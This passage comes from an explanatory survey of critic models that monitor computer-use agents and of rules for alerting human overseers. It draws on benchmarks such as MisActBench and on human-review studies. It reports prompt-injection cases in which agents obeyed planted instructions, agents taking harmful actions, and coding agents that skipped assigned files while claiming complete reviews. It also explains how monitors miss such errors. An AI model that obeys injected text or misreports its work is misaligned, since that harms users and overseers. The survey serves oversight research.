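InferAct's entailment test could let this action through, because saving the subtitles and deleting the video entails saving the subtitles. One-way entailment checks only that the agent does what the user asked, not whether it also does something else.

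The two critics also treat unclear evidence differently. InferAct lets an action run only if the critic affirms that the actor has completed the task or is making proper progress. Under DeAction's prompt, confusion or unclear progress is not enough to call an action misaligned, and the critic needs evidence that the agent is pursuing an unintended goal. InferAct is therefore likely to raise more false alarms, and DeAction to miss more errors.

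DeAction also needs a record of earlier steps to judge the current one. A full history of screenshots is long and hard for a model to interpret, so after each action another model writes a description of what the agent did and what changed on the screen. A description takes about 41 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with more than 1,000 for a screenshot. In a test on a quarter of the benchmark, the critic did better with these descriptions than with screenshots, and took 11 seconds per step instead of 18. It did worst when given only a list of past actions.

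On the same sample, the fast check alone reached 71% precision in 4.2 seconds, and the full analysis alone reached 86% in 13.1 seconds. Using both took 11.3 seconds and gave almost the same precision and the same recall as the full analysis. This saves little time because nearly half of the actions in the benchmark are misaligned and need the full analysis anyway. In live runs, the fast check approved 45% of actions, taking 3.2 seconds for each.

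Ning and colleagues also tested a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. Using it for the fast check and the descriptions cut the cost per step by 65%, from 1.07 to 0.37 cents, without lowering the F1 score. Using it for the four-part analysis lowered F1 from 80% to 71%. A designer on a budget should therefore keep the larger model for this final analysis.

### MisActBench, and why InferAct did badly on it

Ning and colleagues built their benchmark, MisActBench, from 558 trajectories with 2,264 labelled actions. Of the 1,000 misaligned actions, 562 follow an attacker's instructions, 210 cause harm through the agent's own error, and 228 are irrelevant to the task. To collect the attacks, they ran agents on existing security benchmarks and kept the runs in which the attack succeeded.

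Harmful errors without an attacker were much harder to collect. The existing benchmarks yielded only 158 misaligned actions caused by the agents' own failings, and about a sixth of those were harmful. Ning and colleagues therefore made more by altering successful trajectories. For each one, a model chose a plausible mistake from 13 types, such as deleting a file or changing a system setting. They ran that mistake as a separate task, inserted the resulting actions into the original trajectory, and replayed the whole thing so that later screens would show the damage. The deleted video is one of these cases. DeAction caught 72.5% of misaligned actions in the constructed trajectories and 66.5% of comparable ones in the others, so the constructed cases were slightly easier to catch.

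The table compares DeAction with InferAct and Task Shield. Task Shield is an earlier critic that breaks the task and the actions into small instructions and compares them in pairs. All figures are percentages.

| Model used as critic | Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Task Shield | 50.6 | 69.0 | 58.4 |
| | InferAct | 47.1 | 89.0 | 61.6 |
| | DeAction | 80.1 | 63.3 | 70.7 |
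| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Task Shield | 59.5 | 75.8 | 66.6 |
| | InferAct | 48.4 | 96.0 | 64.3 |
| | DeAction | 88.2 | 74.0 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Task Shield | 51.4 | 88.8 | 65.1 |
| | InferAct | 51.4 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| | DeAction | 73.4 | 86.4 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Task Shield | 61.3 | 73.6 | 66.9 |
| | InferAct | 56.0 | 70.1 | 62.3 |
| | DeAction | 89.9 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

InferAct's F1 of 62 to 65% looks respectable until one works out what a critic would score by flagging everything. Its recall would be 100% and its precision 1,000/2,264, or 44.2%, so

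$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.442 \times 1}{0.442 + 1} \approx 0.61$$

InferAct was barely better than that. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it wrongly flagged about 81% of the aligned actions, while DeAction flagged about 8%. Both would have lower precision in ordinary use, where misaligned actions are rarer.

This result does not show that InferAct's idea is wrong. Fang and colleagues designed it for critical actions, which mostly come at the end of a task, when the trajectory contains a lot of evidence about what the actor was trying to do. Ning and colleagues adapted it to judge each step of a computer-use agent, adding screenshots and changing the prompts. An agent that has opened a browser and clicked twice could be doing almost anything, so an inferred task is close to a guess. The completion test is also bound to fail at most steps, so the verdict depends on the question about progress.

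The comparison favoured DeAction because its prompt lists actions that don't count as misaligned, such as recovering from an error or clicking on a blank area, and the instructions to the human annotators contain much the same list. Nobody in this comparison ran DeAction on WebShop or ALFWorld. The safest conclusion is that a critic's score in one setting is poor evidence of its score in another. The gain of "over 15%" that Ning and colleagues report also depends on the model. DeAction beat its stronger rival by 16 points with GPT-5.1 Thinking but by only 9 with Qwen3-VL-32B.

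DeAction's recall was highest for attacks, at 90%, because planted instructions leave visible clues. It was 74% for harmful errors and 68% for irrelevant actions. Some of its mistakes came from misreading the screen. In one case, the agent clicked on the "Slide" menu of a presentation program, but the critic mapped the click's coordinates to the "Window" menu and objected. The critic also missed an attack in which an instruction planted in a document told the agent to open ten terminals to download a dataset. It accepted the instruction as part of the document's own.

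### Critics that approve too readily

The critic that let 174 faulty purchases through is an early example of agreement bias, the tendency of a judge to approve whatever the agent has done. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports this bias in models from more than 13 families, tested as judges of agents that browse the web, use a desktop or control a robot. Some judges detected only half of the failures. The judges also wrote plausible explanations for their wrong verdicts. Rewording the question in more than 28 ways did not remove the bias, and asking for a plain "success or failure" made it worse.

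Andrade and colleagues propose a remedy that reverses InferAct's approach, which hides the task while the critic interprets the trajectory. Before their critic sees what the agent did, it reads the task and the opening screen and describes what a good attempt would look like. It then judges the trajectory against that description. This improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. Both methods make the critic commit to an interpretation of either the task or the trajectory before it can adjust one to fit the other.

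It also helps to tell the critic what to look for. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asking the reviewer to find bugs tended to give the best-calibrated estimates, though it did not remove the overconfidence. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well models find errors in written chains of reasoning. Models given a general prompt caught 31% of missing steps, the hardest errors to detect. Listing the types of error in the prompt raised this to 79%, while the share of sound chains wrongly flagged stayed at 20%. When the prompt was aimed at missing steps, the models caught 90% but flagged half of the sound chains. The study did not test agents' actions, but a purchase that ignores one of the user's requirements is a similar sort of omission.

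### Errors that the actor and the critic share

A critic may misread a request in the same way as the actor, particularly if both run on the same model. The InferAct experiments show little sign of this. GPT-4-Turbo was the actor throughout and also one of the three critics, and as a critic in ALFWorld it caught slightly more of the actor's failures than Llama-3-70B did. Later studies tested for the problem directly and found several versions of it.

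A critic can rate an action too favourably when it judges it in the conversation that produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate the same action either in that conversation or in a new one. In a coding test, they measured how often a model rated a correct program change above a faulty one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its own work in its next message, and 0.89 when it rated it in the same message that contained the work. The inflated ratings went mainly to faulty code. In another test, the bias made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed an attacker's instructions.

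The bias depended on the code appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, and neither did giving it more time to reason. In coding tests, the bias also largely vanished when the model judged someone else's work in that position, so a developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of examples may never see it. Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks, mostly with a single action, and don't know how large the effect is in long trajectories. Developers can easily avoid the bias by calling the critic in a new context, as InferAct and DeAction do.

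However, a new context doesn't give the critic new knowledge. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models judged other models' answers. When both had the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct, so judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same provider. A critic from another provider might therefore be better, although *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same one. Models' mistakes also become more alike as the models become more capable, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). If that continues, critics will be more likely to make the same errors as the most capable actors, whose errors are the hardest for people to spot.

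The same problem limits what a panel of critics can add. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label 1,000 items of text. If their errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong together on less than one item. They were all wrong on 51. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\rho}$$

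independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. Five answers from a single model will usually be more alike than answers from different models. If their correlation were 0.8, they would be worth 1.2 votes. That probably explains why self-consistency did so little in the InferAct experiments, and Andrade and colleagues also found that majority voting did not cure agreement bias.

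Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested a second model more directly. He planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. The gain may have come from the outside model being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models, since two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. The study deserves less weight than the others because it is small, has a single author, and lost some of its data when he could not confirm where it came from.

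A critic that runs on the same model as the actor can still find errors if it looks at something the actor did not. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that the actor has to attend to the whole task, while the critic can concentrate on one claim and look up its source or repeat a calculation. The critic can also compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree. The actor has the same tools but no particular reason to use them on that claim. The two still share blind spots where neither checks, or where the available evidence can't settle the question.

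When agents that work at a computer's command line test their own results, a failed test is much more informative than a passed one. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten such agents, all of which tested their results almost every time before finishing. When a test indicated an error, it was right about 93% of the time. But the agents detected only 61% of their wrong results, and when they found no error, the result was correct in only about half of cases.

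Critics may also claim to have checked more than they did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs, and in most of those runs either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. It recommends that a critic state what it checked and where, separately from how confident it is. In the window shades example, the critic would report that the size selected on the product page is "custom" and that the user requested 66 by 66 inches. The user can compare those two facts in a few seconds, regardless of which model reported them.

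## Deciding when to bring in the human

Once the critic has estimated how likely an action is to be misaligned, the program must decide whether to interrupt the person. An alert takes the person's time, and they may still miss the error or block a good action. A sensible rule is to alert the person only when the harm a review could prevent outweighs these drawbacks.

### An alert rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the action is misaligned and $C$ the harm if the program carries out a misaligned action. A review costs $k$. The person catches a misaligned action with probability $h$ and wrongly blocks an aligned one with probability $f$. Each wrongly blocked action costs $B$. $C$, $k$ and $B$ are in the same unit, such as euros.

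Running the action without a review has an expected cost of $pC$. With an alert, the expected cost is

$$k + p(1-h)C + (1-p)fB,$$

because the review always costs something, some misaligned actions slip past the person, and the person stops some good ones. The alert is worthwhile if this sum is smaller than $pC$, which simplifies to

$$p\,h\,C > k + (1-p)\,f\,B.$$

The left side is the harm that the review can be expected to prevent, and the right side is what the review costs. Solving for $p$ gives the threshold:

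$$p^* = \frac{k + fB}{hC + fB}$$

With the invented values $h = 0.9$, $C = 100$, $k = 2$, $f = 0.05$ and $B = 10$, the threshold is 2.5/90.5, or about 2.8%. If the person catches only three errors in ten ($h = 0.3$), the threshold rises to 2.5/30.5, or about 8.2%. A weaker reviewer should receive fewer alerts because each alert prevents less harm.

Some critics, such as the one in Claude Code, can also block an action themselves. If blocking a good action causes a loss of $B$ and blocking a bad one causes none, the expected loss from blocking is $(1-p)B$. With the careful reviewer, asking has the lowest expected loss of the three options when $p$ is between 2.8% and about 38%. With the weak reviewer, that range shrinks to between 8.2% and 9.4%. The program should run the action if $p$ is below the range for its reviewer and block it without asking anyone if $p$ is above.

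Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a similar threshold for an agent that can hand its task to a stronger model. If $b$ is the probability that the agent will succeed alone, $q$ the probability that the stronger model will succeed, $\gamma$ the cost of the handover and $L$ the cost of a wrong answer, the agent should hand over at the end of its work when

$$b < q - \frac{\gamma}{L}.$$

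With the values in his simulation ($q = 0.9$, $\gamma = 0.15$, $L = 1$), this means a chance of failure above 25%. The stronger model replaces the agent's answer even when that answer was right, so its 10% failure rate applies to every answer it replaces, whereas a person who approves a good action leaves it unchanged.

Both rules depend on an accurate estimate of the risk, and InferAct's average calibration error of about 0.23 is roughly eight times a threshold of 2.8%. Shaikh proves that, at the threshold where both options have the same expected loss, using estimated probabilities adds a loss of at most $L$ times their average distance from the true ones. He also simulated agents that were confidently wrong. When 30% of the failing cases produced the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help in 37% of cases instead of 47%. The signals were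 artificial, but any threshold rule would have this problem, since an error that looks like a success doesn't trigger a request.

### When the person can review only a few actions

The alert rule treats each action separately, so if several actions exceed the threshold and the person has time for only one, the program has to rank them. Suppose three alerts arise while an agent is dealing with the plumber's invoice. The table keeps the earlier illustrative values except for $p$ and $C$, and gives costs in euros.

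| Proposed action | Probability misaligned | Harm if wrong | Net benefit of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite an older invoice | 40% | 20 | 4.9 |
| Tell the plumber that the money is on its way | 20% | 5 | −1.5 |
| Pay 240 euros to a new account | 10% | 240 | 19.2 |

A ranking by probability would put the payment last, although reviewing it would bring the most benefit. The message is not worth reviewing. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues more generally that a ranking should also account for how severe an error is, how much the reviewer can do about it and how long the review takes. If review times differ, the program can rank actions by net benefit per minute of review.

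Alerts usually arrive one at a time, so the program can't compare them all at once. Instead, it can add to $k$ the value of the review the person would have to give up. If that review would typically be worth 10 in the first example, $k$ rises from 2 to 12 and the threshold from 2.8% to 13.8%. A designer would have to estimate this value from past alerts and adjust it as the workload changes.

When the number of reviews is fixed and every review costs the same, the critic's scores don't need to be calibrated, because, as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out, selecting the cases with the worst scores depends only on their order. But calibration matters once the harm varies. Suppose one action has a 2% chance of causing 1,000 euros of damage and another has a 20% chance of causing 200. Their expected harms are 20 and 40 euros, so the second deserves the review. A critic that reports 20% and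 40% ranks their probabilities correctly, but the expected harms become 200 and 80 euros, so the program picks the first action instead.

More alerts can also make the reviewer less reliable. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a simulated reviewer is reliable up to a certain number of reviews, then deteriorates towards a floor of 20%. The threshold therefore both depends on $h$ and affects it. If the designer lowers it to catch more errors, the extra alerts may use up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous ones. The simulation assumes this decline and does not measure it in people, so designers can't use it to determine how many alerts are too many.

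Limits on how many questions an agent can ask should exempt the confirmations that protect the user. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives an agent a budget for optional questions, such as clarifications and suggestions. Steps that the policy requires, such as checking the user's identity or getting explicit consent before a consequential action, don't count towards this budget. Otherwise, an agent that had used up its questions on the layout of a report might be unable to ask for consent before making a payment.

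### What triggers the request

The simplest trigger is a threshold on the critic's score, as in InferAct. Fang and colleagues compared InferAct with having a checker validate every attempt. Success rates for the version of InferAct that gives a probability were on average 3.5% lower with yes-or-no feedback and 7% lower with written advice, but it reduced human interventions by up to 50%. These runs used the datasets' answers in place of a person, so $h = 1$ and $f = 0$. With a fallible person, both arrangements would do worse, but the reduction in interventions might matter more because a tired reviewer would have less to check.

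#### The actor's own uncertainty

A program can also measure how unsure the actor is when it chooses an action. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, built an agent that uses a small model by default and calls a larger one when the small model is uncertain. No person takes part. The small model first reasons about the situation and then writes an action. The best of their measures was the average surprise over the $L$ tokens $y_i$ of that action, given the prompt $x$:

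$$u = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

If $u$ is above a threshold, the program discards the action, and the larger model reasons again from the start and chooses another. Computing $u$ requires access to the token probabilities but no extra calls to the model.

Piatrashyn and colleagues measured the uncertainty of the action because the uncertainty of the preceding reasoning was less informative. They had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps from ALFWorld as right or wrong, then tested a related measure, average token entropy. Given one wrong step and one right one, it was higher for the wrong step 71% of the time when computed on actions and 60% when computed on reasoning, where chance is 50%. They then ran the small model on 100 tasks and set the threshold to trigger about five calls to the large model per task. The main test had fewer calls (3.6 per task with Qwen3-80B as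 the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one), partly because each call changed the steps that followed.

In ALFWorld, Qwen3-80B alone completed 68.3% of 400 tasks and GPT-5.2 alone completed 78.3%. Combining them, with uncertainty determining when to call GPT-5.2, completed 80.8% while using GPT-5.2 for about 15% of steps. Calling GPT-5.2 at random steps, about equally often, completed 77.0%. Most of the improvement over Qwen3-80B therefore came from having a stronger model take some of the steps, and choosing those steps by uncertainty added about four points. The standard errors were between one and three points, so the exact size of this advantage is unclear, but choosing steps by uncertainty beat choosing them at random in every combination of models tested.

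Most of the calls for help in ALFWorld came late, because the small model grew more uncertain as it went further down a bad path. A late call is acceptable when the helper is another model that can continue from there. It is less useful for preventing harm, since the actor may already have taken the damaging step with full confidence. The actor's uncertainty is also about which action to take, and may not indicate whether it has understood the user. For example, an agent that has misread "cancel my job" can still be quite sure which command to issue.

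#### Learned rules for asking

A learned policy can predict whether help would improve the result. This is a better criterion than the agent's uncertainty, because the helper may also be unable to answer a question the agent is very unsure about. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) define the value of support as the probability that the outcome with help would be materially better than the outcome without it. In the alert rule, $p \times h$ plays this role. Kiyani and colleagues limit the missed-support error, the share of cases where help would have mattered but the agent acted alone. They prove that the policy that meets this limit with the fewest requests asks for help whenever the value of support exceeds a threshold.

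The program finds out whether help was useful only when it asks. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm therefore always asks when the predicted value $s$ is above the current threshold $\lambda$, and asks with a small probability $\mu$ when it is below. If a request below the threshold turns out to have been useful, the algorithm lowers the threshold. It counts each such case $1/\mu$ times to account for similar cases in which the program didn't ask. If a request above the threshold is useful, the algorithm raises the threshold slightly. It also uses these results to learn to predict the value of support from the task's text. The guarantee on missed support holds even if the predictions are poor, but poor predictions lead to more requests.

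The tests covered medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics, with three models on each, and compared how often each method asked for help at the same rate of missed support. In all 12 combinations of task and model, the policy that learned from the text asked less often than the model did when the model decided for itself. Using a threshold on the model's stated confidence sometimes led to fewer requests than the model made on its own and sometimes to many more. The help came from datasets, database queries or a stronger model, so the results don't show how the policy would cope with a person who is busy or mistaken. The guarantee also counts every missed case equally, while a program that guards payments would need to weight missed cases by harm, as the alert rule does.

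*Learning to Ask* (2026) trains a small model to call a larger one. The small model learned to call more often on harder benchmarks and to adapt its questions to the permitted answer length. When long answers were permitted, its questions were increasingly about the original task itself.

Wang, He and Lu (2026) did involve people in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*. Their system, AHCE, plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools, and asks a human expert for help when it is stuck. A fixed rule determines when it asks. A subtask counts as failed when it exceeds a step limit, and the agent asks for help after more than three failures in a row. The system does learn how to question the expert. They used reinforcement learning to train a second model to hold a short dialogue and turn the answers into a plan. They trained it on a question-answering dataset with no Minecraft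 data, so that it would learn to question people without learning facts about the game.

Ten experienced players each helped the agent through 15 tasks. The table gives the success rates and the time the expert spent on each hard task.

| Method | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | Expert's time per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human help | 64% | 10% | None |
| Expert reads the agent's log and advises | 86% | 68% | 310 seconds |
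| Expert answers the trained model's questions | 96% | 82% | 79 seconds |

On hard tasks, access to an expert alone accounted for 58 of the 72 points gained. The trained questioner added the other 14 and cut the expert's time by about three quarters.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of failures allowed. When the agent was making a stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one failure to three reduced the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%, but success fell sharply when the limit was raised further. For a simpler task, making a wooden sword, a limit of five still worked. Counting failures works in a game where failing to mine a stone only wastes time. It would not stop an agent from buying the wrong product, because the purchase would go through without registering as a failure.

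### Three reasons to ask

These systems bring in the human for different reasons. The instruction may be ambiguous, the agent may lack knowledge, or the critic may flag an action as possibly misaligned. A trigger that works well for one reason can be useless for another.

Suppose the user writes "pay the plumber's invoice" and the inbox contains two. Only the user knows which one they meant, so a stronger model or a plumbing expert can't help. InferAct would probably miss this problem, because it assumes that the instruction is clear, and paying either invoice would match the instruction. A system can detect the ambiguity by listing the plausible interpretations. Kiyani and colleagues describe KnowNo, an earlier system that asks for help whenever more than one candidate remains after a statistical test.

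Missing knowledge is different because the answer doesn't have to come from the user. AHCE's agent wandered on the surface looking for stone until an expert told it to dig down, and any experienced player could have told it that. Often the agent can find the answer itself. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent has to pick the cheapest supplier, out of four, that can deliver in time, but the user hasn't stated the deadline. The agent can search a packet of six documents for it or ask a person whose attention several agents share. To choose well, it has to weigh the effort of another search against the delay that asking would cause another agent.

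When an action the actor is about to take seems misaligned, the program asks a person for a verdict on that action. The person needs authority over the outcome and enough information to judge the action, but doesn't have to know how to do the task.

*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works on human-AI collaboration and finds that methods for measuring a model's uncertainty about its own predictions and plans are far more developed than methods for measuring other kinds of uncertainty, including ambiguity about what the person meant. A designer who adopts a ready-made uncertainty score should therefore check which kinds it measures.

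### When to ask

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a clarification loses its value. They removed a piece of information from each task's instructions and supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that an agent with full instructions would need. The agent could not ask for it, so the results reflect the value of the information, not the agent's skill in asking. The study covers 84 task variants, four models and more than 6,000 runs.

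The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the agent hasn't been told what to produce, a missing input means it hasn't been told which data to use, and a missing constraint means it hasn't been told a rule it must follow.

| Missing information | Never given | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
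| Goal, tool use | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, tool use | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, coding | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, coding | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| Constraint, coding | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action. In practice, the agent should establish the goal before it starts work.

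Gulati and colleagues' coding results contradict their further claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Even 90% of the way through a task, learning the goal raised success from 46% to 71%, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can undo other actions. The samples are small, with 18 to 31 model-task pairs per row, which may be why some clarified agents beat those that had full instructions from the start. On a third benchmark, which tests office tasks, the agents failed so often even with full instructions that timing made little difference.

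When agents could decide for themselves whether to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. In 300 sessions on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, while Claude succeeded in 11%, so more questions don't necessarily lead to better results. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show whether the questions affected the success rates.

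Questions about missing knowledge can wait a little longer than questions about the goal, since the agent may find the answer on its own. Waiting helped in Shaikh's simulation. One rule compared only handing a case over now with never handing it over. It handed over 62% of cases at the first step and got 93.4% of answers right. Another rule also allowed for the evidence still to come. It handed over 40% of cases in all and got 96.0% right, at a lower total cost.

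A critic can derail a sound plan by interrupting too early, so it helps to wait. But waiting is safe only while the next step can't do lasting damage. The program's last useful chance to alert the person, who may have been doing something else, is therefore just before a critical action.

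## Giving the human a decision they can make well

An alert prevents harm only if the person who receives it makes the right decision. In the alert rule, $h$ is the chance that this person catches a misaligned action, and $f$ is the chance that they block an aligned one. In studies of real people, $h$ was lower than the 0.9 in the earlier example, and in some it was much lower.

### How well people review agents' actions

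Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 post. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To test whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Claude Code's critic blocked 89% of the same commands.

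The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also makes the critic and was explaining why the critic had become the default. It does not report how many harmless commands the testers rejected, so $f$ is unknown. But its data from real use are consistent with the test results. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

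If $h$ really is 0.136, then under the alert rule and the example costs used earlier, asking such a reviewer is not the best option at any level of risk. The program would do better to run the action or block it without asking.

People do examine some requests more closely. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They can judge a plan against their own goals, whereas judging a shell command takes technical knowledge and some patience. But users may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so this figure doesn't show that they are good at spotting dangerous ones.

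*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that are harder to see. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but still passed the supplied checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

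Asking reviewers how sure they are reveals little about whether they are right. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. They also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though part of that time presumably went on the repair.

Skill helped in this study. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Expertise did not always help in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), where 303 participants did realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate from a set of CVs, with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one scenario, a hidden note in a CV swayed the agent's recommendation. Only 8.6% of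 participants noticed an attack, though 75.3% had felt confident that they could recognise AI risks. Technical experts did worse than other people in some scenarios. Li and colleagues attribute this to experts trusting the agent's process and neglecting the content. The participants were busy with a task and did not know that the study was about security, so the result measures how often people become suspicious unprompted. People who have received an alert should do better.

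Careful review also takes time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each. In the last, employees of a large technology firm judged answers that a web-browsing agent had produced. Using the agent's standard record of steps and screenshots, they took nearly four minutes per answer and judged correctly 73% of the time. In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

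### Fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The critic's rejection rate did not change with session length.

A visible failure can restore attention, but perhaps not for long. In some of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the agent's code visibly failed its checks. Participants then fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after an intervening task with correct code. The second result comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a single success may have been enough to make them relax.

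People also change how they supervise over months of use, as Anthropic examined in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, new users let Claude Code approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt when something seems unusual. This uses attention more efficiently than approving each step, but it doesn't catch silent defects, because the user has to see a problem in time to stop it.

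Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement instead of looking for evidence. Unlike fatigue, which builds up through repetition, it can affect the first decision of the day. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when a flowchart summarised the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

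A critic that filters requests should reduce the overseer's fatigue. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the critic, like Anthropic's, flags 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones. Without the critic, the person would face 1,000 requests, ten of which they should refuse. With it, they would receive about 12 alerts, about eight of them for dangerous actions, so each alert would be worth reading. However, the critic would miss one or two dangerous actions, and the person couldn't catch these however carefully they read the alerts.

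The effect on automation bias is probably less favourable, because each alert now means that the critic has flagged a problem. A person who learns that two alerts in three are justified may start rejecting all of them unread. They would then add nothing to the critic's judgement and block four harmless actions. They may also stop watching the agent between alerts because they assume the critic would flag any problem. Anthropic's testers saw ordinary prompts, not a critic's selection, so the experiment can't show how strong these effects are.

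### People and critics working together

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) is the best-known early test of such a team. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique code written by ChatGPT. To produce training examples with known errors, contractors inserted bugs into the code and described them as if they had found them during a review. The researchers then compared critiques written by people, by the model, and by people who could edit the model's draft.

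The model found more bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported problems that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to change correct code. Teams of a person and the model found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems, so the person helped mainly by removing these.

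That division of labour is encouraging but doesn't seem to be typical. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as approving or blocking an action. Writing a critique is a more open-ended task, in which a person can keep the good parts of a draft and delete the rest.

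In Anthropic's experiment, the critic blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers blocked only six that the critic had allowed. From Anthropic's figures, we can calculate that if either one could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the critic alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the critic caught but only 5% of the 116 that it missed, so a distracted person is a weak backup for a good critic.

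In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a different kind of help, an interface with a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from each item to the relevant screenshot. The researchers wrote these aids by hand from the agent's own account. Like a critic that shares the actor's errors, the checklist therefore showed a green tick when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement.

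Participants found errors faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. The scores also imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new interface, rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

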